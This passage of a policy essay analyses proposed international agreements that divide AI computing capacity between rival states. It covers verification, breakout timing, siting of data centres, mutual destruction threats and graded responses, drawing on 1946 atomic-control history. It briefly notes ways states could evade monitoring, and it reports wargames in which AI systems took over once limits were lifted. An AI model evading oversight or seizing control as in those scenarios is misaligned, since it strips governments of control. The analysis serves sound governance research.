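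Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under three of the four alternatives he named, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how developers train it. He conceded that there was a serious case that the fourth would be less worrying. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of services kept no data, and asked whether the critic had a better way to stop governments from becoming authoritarian. A commenter answered that any group powerful enough to carry out the plan would prefer the version without the privacy rules.

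The concession about data is more persuasive than the comparison with other plans, because it would reduce the harm whatever the alternatives are. It would also make verification harder. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator must keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, so a customer could not have a conversation deleted before then. The parties could draw their samples within a day and let operators delete the rest, but inspectors could then no longer recheck all the old records with better software. Cankaya sees such rechecking as one of the main ways to catch a clever cheat.

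Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose monitoring only large-scale computing, strictly limiting what the devices can send out, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards would mainly protect a state from its rivals, and would do less for a citizen whose own government orders a company to hand over the stored conversations.

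The surveillance objection is much weaker against power meters and link limits, which work without stored conversations. States that cared most about privacy could use only these, ban large training runs in deployment buildings, and accept that some research would pass as deployment. They could allow for that research by setting the development budget lower, for example at 15 per cent instead of 20.

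## Where the capacity sits and what follows a breach

An 80–20 budget leaves every chip running and under the control of a government that may later stop complying. Suppose the leading state from the earlier example, with 10 million H100-equivalents, expels the inspectors and uses all its chips for development instead of the permitted 2 million. It immediately has five times as much development capacity, without building or buying anything. Such a fast move from permitted to forbidden capacity or use, whether open or secret, is called breakout.

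### How much time a breakout leaves

If a state may use a fraction *d* of its chips for development, breakout multiplies its development capacity by 1 ÷ *d*. Research would speed up by less. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which implies that five times the compute makes it about three times as fast. Each row of the table assumes that an explosion would take a year on the permitted chips.

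| Share permitted for development | Gain in development capacity | Length of the explosion after breakout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.4 months |
| 20% | 5 times | 3.9 months |
| 5% | 20 times | 1.5 months |

A stricter budget slows the permitted work, but it also gives a state more to gain by breaking out and gives the others less time to stop it.

Under the 20 per cent budget, the other parties would have less than four months to notice the breakout, agree on what was happening and make a response take effect. Noticing could be quick, since expelling inspectors would itself be a warning and a power meter may detect a large training run within a day. Detection would be much slower if it relied on monthly visits. In the 80,000 Hours interview transcript *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo worries that a company could wait for the auditors to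 leave and then have a month without oversight. At five times the permitted capacity, it could do five months of permitted computing in that time. He would have research data centres publish their logs as they work.

Devices that limit traffic between groups of servers can add further delay if they are installed in deployment buildings. A state would have to replace them before it could train a large model there, and inspectors on the site would see the work begin.

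Breakout also threatens the two sides unequally. If the leader breaks out, its advantage over the follower in development rises from 10:1 to 50:1, and the follower can only bring it back to 10:1 by breaking out too. If the follower breaks out, the leader's advantage falls to 2:1, and the leader can restore it to 10:1 by doing the same. The follower therefore has more reason than the leader to care where the other side's chips are and who can turn them off.

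### The 1946 plan to spread atomic plants

American officials faced a similar problem in 1946, when every plant that made material for atomic bombs was in the United States. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. States would be allowed to run safer reactors under licence.

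The report rejected inspection of national plants as the only safeguard because rivalry would tempt states to cheat. Under its plan, opening a uranium mine would itself be a breach, whatever the state said the uranium was for. Inspectors would find it far easier to detect a banned operation than to work out whether a lawful one served an unlawful purpose. The same reasoning favours keeping AI development and deployment in separate buildings.

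The Authority's charter would also include a plan for locating plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. According to the report, the Authority was not expected to defend its plants against the host country, and a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. If a state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, so they need not fall behind. The seizure would also be a clear sign of warlike intent.

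The plan could rely on this partly because atomic breakout was slow. The licensed power reactors would use denatured fuel, which a state would have to purify before it could make a bomb. The report estimated that a state that diverted fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. A state that seizes a data centre of working chips can start using them the same day. Spreading the chips among states would still keep one state from getting all of them, but the others would have much less time to react.

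#### The dispute over quotas

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history from Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The Soviet Union refused and proposed banning atomic weapons instead.

The UN General Assembly approved a version of the American plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948. The treaty would distribute dangerous facilities among countries by quota, according to Britain's summary in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky also wanted quotas, but for raw materials and atomic fuel that states would hold themselves. He objected that international ownership would violate sovereignty, let the control agency paralyse a country's development, and give its inspectors a map of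 Soviet military targets.

Both camps wanted quotas, but the majority wanted them to determine where plants that no state owned would be located, while the Soviet Union wanted them to apply to national holdings. According to United Nations records, a defender of the majority plan told the General Assembly that if states kept the plants, inspection would be no stronger than those states' good faith. Neither camp had settled the numbers. United Nations minutes show that a delegate in a committee debate listed the location of plants and the distribution of quotas among the questions still unresolved.

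The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Canada tried again in August 1949. They spent much of their second meeting arguing over whether to discuss the ban on weapons or the control system first. The Soviet delegate said there was no reason for controls without a ban, while the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, said states with atomic weapons would need protection before giving them up. On 23 September, while the talks were still going on, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

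A leading AI state would probably take Cadogan's position and refuse to give up chips until verification worked. The trailing state would suspect the leader of using the delay to pull further ahead.

### At home, on neutral ground or with the rival

States could agree on where to put the chips they own, though no government is likely to hand its chips to an international authority. The chips' location determines who could take control of them in a crisis.

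| | At home | In a neutral state | On the other party's territory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can seize the chips? | The owner's government, immediately | The host, or whichever party gets troops there first | The other party |
| Who can switch them off from outside? | Nobody, unless the chips need a rival's codes | The host, by cutting the power | The other party, by cutting the power |
| Who can inspect them? | Rivals, if the owner lets them in | Both parties, if the host agrees | The other party, with little to stop it |
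| What is the main risk? | Breakout | Pressure on the host | Blackmail and stolen models |

Moving some of the deployment chips abroad would make breakout less useful. Suppose the leader keeps its 2 million development chips and 2 million deployment chips at home, and puts the other 6 million in a country that would switch them off if the leader broke the agreement. Breakout would then only double the leader's development capacity, from 2 million chips to 4 million. Customers could still use the chips abroad over the internet. The parties would have to count these chips by owner or user, since counting by location would assign all 6 million to the host.

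A neutral host may not stay neutral, even if it seems the fairest choice. The follower would worry that the host depended on the leader for trade or defence, and the leader would worry about a coup or a bribe. Hosting on the rival's territory avoids relying on a third country's goodwill, but the leader would be unlikely to put 6 million of its best chips within reach of Chinese police. China would have the same objection to putting its chips in Virginia.

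Plan A proposes something in between. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. Kokotajlo is open to other hosts and expects several countries to volunteer, because a country with no AI industry could ask for money, a share of the data centres, and access to see what happens inside them. It would also gain power, since it could destroy the data centres itself. Friedman replies that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of states with their own interests. This seems right, at least for Canada, where the government would have to explain to voters why it was hosting Chinese facilities that American troops might storm.

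### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A sites data centres so that, if the deal fails, each side can destroy those the other has built since signing it. Plan A calls this threat mutually assured compute destruction. The plan lets total compute keep growing, so without the threat a renewed race would start with far more hardware than before. According to Forethought's Davidson, total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

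Each side could carry out the threat in two ways. New chips on either side would stop working without regular coded messages from the other. If someone got round the codes, each side could also send troops to seize the other's data centres, and Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips first. He says some people he consulted found putting data centres abroad politically absurd, while others distrusted anything as technical as the codes, so the plan includes both measures.

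Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar idea that needs no treaty, a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. Kokotajlo wants to make the destruction as bloodless as possible. He argues that missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia could start a world war, while a fight over a site in Mongolia might not.

#### Whether anyone would carry it out

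Davidson's main objection to the comparison with nuclear weapons is that fear of retaliation, which stops states from launching them, could also stop states from punishing a breach of Plan A. A state that punished a breach would lose its own data centres too. It would also have to destroy the other side's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then factories and robots like these would make up most of the physical economy.

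A rough calculation shows that the threat weakens as a state comes to depend more on AI. Suppose the state would lose everything it values if its rival's breakout went badly, and a fraction *e* of it by losing its own data centres and factories. If destroying the rival's would certainly stop the breakout, the state should do so only if it thinks the chance of disaster is greater than *e*. A 15 per cent risk therefore justifies acting when AI supports a tenth of what the state values, but not when it supports half. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would start high and rise.

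He considers the cost useful, because governments should not destroy each other's chips over a tariff. A state would use the threat only against something it feared more than that cost, and handle everything else with ordinary diplomacy. But he concedes that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president believes that researchers have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are unconvinced, but not frightened enough to wreck the world economy, so the United States goes ahead. He thinks the world would still be better off than without a deal, because it would have had several years to prepare and the risk would have looked modest. That depends on governments judging the risk correctly, and his biggest worry about the plan is that they might not.

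Speed is another difficulty. Davidson points out that if the explosion takes two weeks, a few days of deliberation could be fatal. Before the attack, a state might copy its trained models elsewhere, disable the chips' codes or fly in troops to defend its sites. Davidson suggests banning each side's military from the area around its own data centres. He also raises the possibility of letting AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once the stockpile of chips is large enough. This would make the threat more believable, but one software error could destroy much of the world's computing capacity.

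#### False alarms and other quarrels

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can detect one. In AI, it says, the equivalent signal would be a panel of experts who often disagree agreeing that some research might be dangerous. This objection is strong against Plan A, which relies heavily on judgements about which research is safe. It is weaker against an agreement on shares, because a locked-out inspector or a large training run in a deployment building is a signal much closer to a detected missile launch.

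A state could also use the threat in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. The critic imagines China triggering the destruction because it relies less on AI than the United States does. If two economies are the same size, and AI supports 30 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other, the second would be almost 30 per cent larger than the first after both lost their AI. China might in turn fear an unstable American president. In the critic's view, both governments would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival.

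Friedman expects deliberately vulnerable data centres to invite seizure, sabotage or a first strike during a false alarm. Nuclear forces deter partly because enough of them would survive an attack to hit back. The codes would partly preserve this ability to retaliate, because a state that lost its data centres could still stop sending codes. They would not help against a false alarm, and both sides might lose everything because of a faulty sensor.

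A third power would make enforcement harder. Davidson notes that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's capacity, and could not stop China and Europe if they broke out of the agreement together.

Davidson's proposed ban on new data centres would make the threat largely unnecessary. Kokotajlo said he would also be very happy with that version. He prefers to let hardware grow because states can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm, and because extra compute would let companies use safer but less efficient methods. An apportionment agreement that began with a freeze would be closer to Davidson's version, but it would still have to deal with breakout, since the leader could misuse the chips it already had.

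### Milder responses

Most breaches would not justify destroying anything. Suppose inspectors calculate that 65,000 chips are missing from a party with 3.25 million, which receives 400,000 new ones a year. The other parties could respond in stages:

1. Consultation. The party gets a short, fixed time to explain the gap. Officials who already talk every day could settle many such cases as paperwork errors.
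2. Special inspection. Inspectors ask to enter a place that is not on the register. The 1946 report suggested that they should first convince an international court that they had good reason, and the court would then ask the state for access. This protects states from fishing expeditions but gives a cheat time to move chips.
3. Loss of chip supply. The factories stop shipping to the party until it accounts for the missing chips. If its stock would otherwise have grown at the recent world rate of 3.3 times a year, four months of this would leave it with a third fewer chips than it expected.
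4. Suspension of part of its share. The party loses some of next year's allowance, or switches off some of the chips it has. Kokotajlo notes that inspectors can already confirm that chips are off by going to the data centre and feeling whether they are cold.
5. Withdrawal. The other parties stop observing their own limits, at once or after a notice period.

A penalty has to be larger than the overrun because some cheating goes undetected. If a party with 65,000 extra chips has an even chance of being caught, it must stand to lose at least 130,000 chips if caught, or it can expect to gain by cheating. OPEC's penalty, a promise to pump less oil later, falls well short of this.

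Of these measures, cutting off supply is the most useful against a state that buys its chips and the least useful against one that makes them. China could hardly cut the United States off from Nvidia's chips, so it would need joint control over new chips, as in *Introducing Plan A*, or another way to penalize an American breach. Cutting off new supply would also do little to stop a breakout, since the state would already have the chips it needs.

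Plan A's codes could provide a response stronger than a diplomatic protest but milder than destruction. If codes came in batches, a party could withhold them from a tenth of its rival's chips and resume supplying them when the dispute was over. Nobody would lose any hardware, and a rival penalized by mistake would lose days of computing rather than an industry. However, each side would have to trust the other not to withhold codes during a trade dispute.

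The stages could also take about seven weeks: one for consultation, two to arrange an inspection and a month for bargaining. That would fit within the 3.9 months that a breakout under the 20 per cent budget might leave, but not within the two weeks that Plan A gives for 2033. The parties should therefore agree in advance on a few events, such as the expulsion of inspectors, that let them skip to the later stages.

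### Who would decide

A joint commission of the parties suits rivals best because neither can outvote the other. It could also work continuously. In the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says he wants the American and Chinese governments to be in contact the way American and Soviet staffs were in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side constantly calling one another. The commission's weakness is that the accused party has half the votes and can block any finding against itself.

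An international agency could reach a finding without the accused party's consent. But the governments that matter most would worry about being outvoted, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s. It complained that the proposed atomic agency would act by majority vote and that the United States could always count on a majority.

The parties could separate inspection from the response to a breach. An agency's inspectors would count chips and publish their findings, and no party could veto an inspection or a report. If the inspectors found a breach, a joint commission would try to negotiate a remedy. If it reached no agreement within a set time, each party could suspend its own obligations to a degree listed in the treaty. The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's plan because it would have had to submit to penalties that others had voted for. No party would have to do so under this arrangement, but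 the accused could not stop the others from responding. Smaller states would get reliable information but little say over the response.

### How long a deal might last

The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, which implies a median life of just under 11 years if the risk is constant. The 48 per cent is a judgement, not a calculation from past treaties. A staff member at Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, is more optimistic about heavily restricting the supply of compute. In a comment on the project's announcement, he says he thinks that in many cases this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. He gives no derivation, and the delay could outlast the treaty.

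Earlier arms treaties give a similar range. The Washington naval limits, START and New START each lasted between 15 and 18 years, and Russia suspended the CFE Treaty 17 years after signing it. An AI agreement would probably not last as long, because the weapons in those treaties changed more slowly than AI does and no country could gain a decisive advantage in a few months by leaving.

Domestic politics may be a bigger threat to the agreement than cheating. If each American presidential election had a one-in-five chance of producing a president who abandoned the deal, there would be a 49 per cent chance of this happening within three elections. Kokotajlo's team saw something similar in roughly two of about ten exercises in which players acted as governments and companies under a version of Plan A. In those exercises, the players restricted how much compute companies could use for development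 but did not make the research transparent. After a few years they had learned little about making AI safe. A new administration then lifted the limits, development sped up, and AI systems took over. The players' own beliefs shape such games, so the results are weak evidence of the odds. But they point to a weakness in an agreement that only divides chips, because nothing in it ensures that anyone uses the extra time to learn how to make AI safe.
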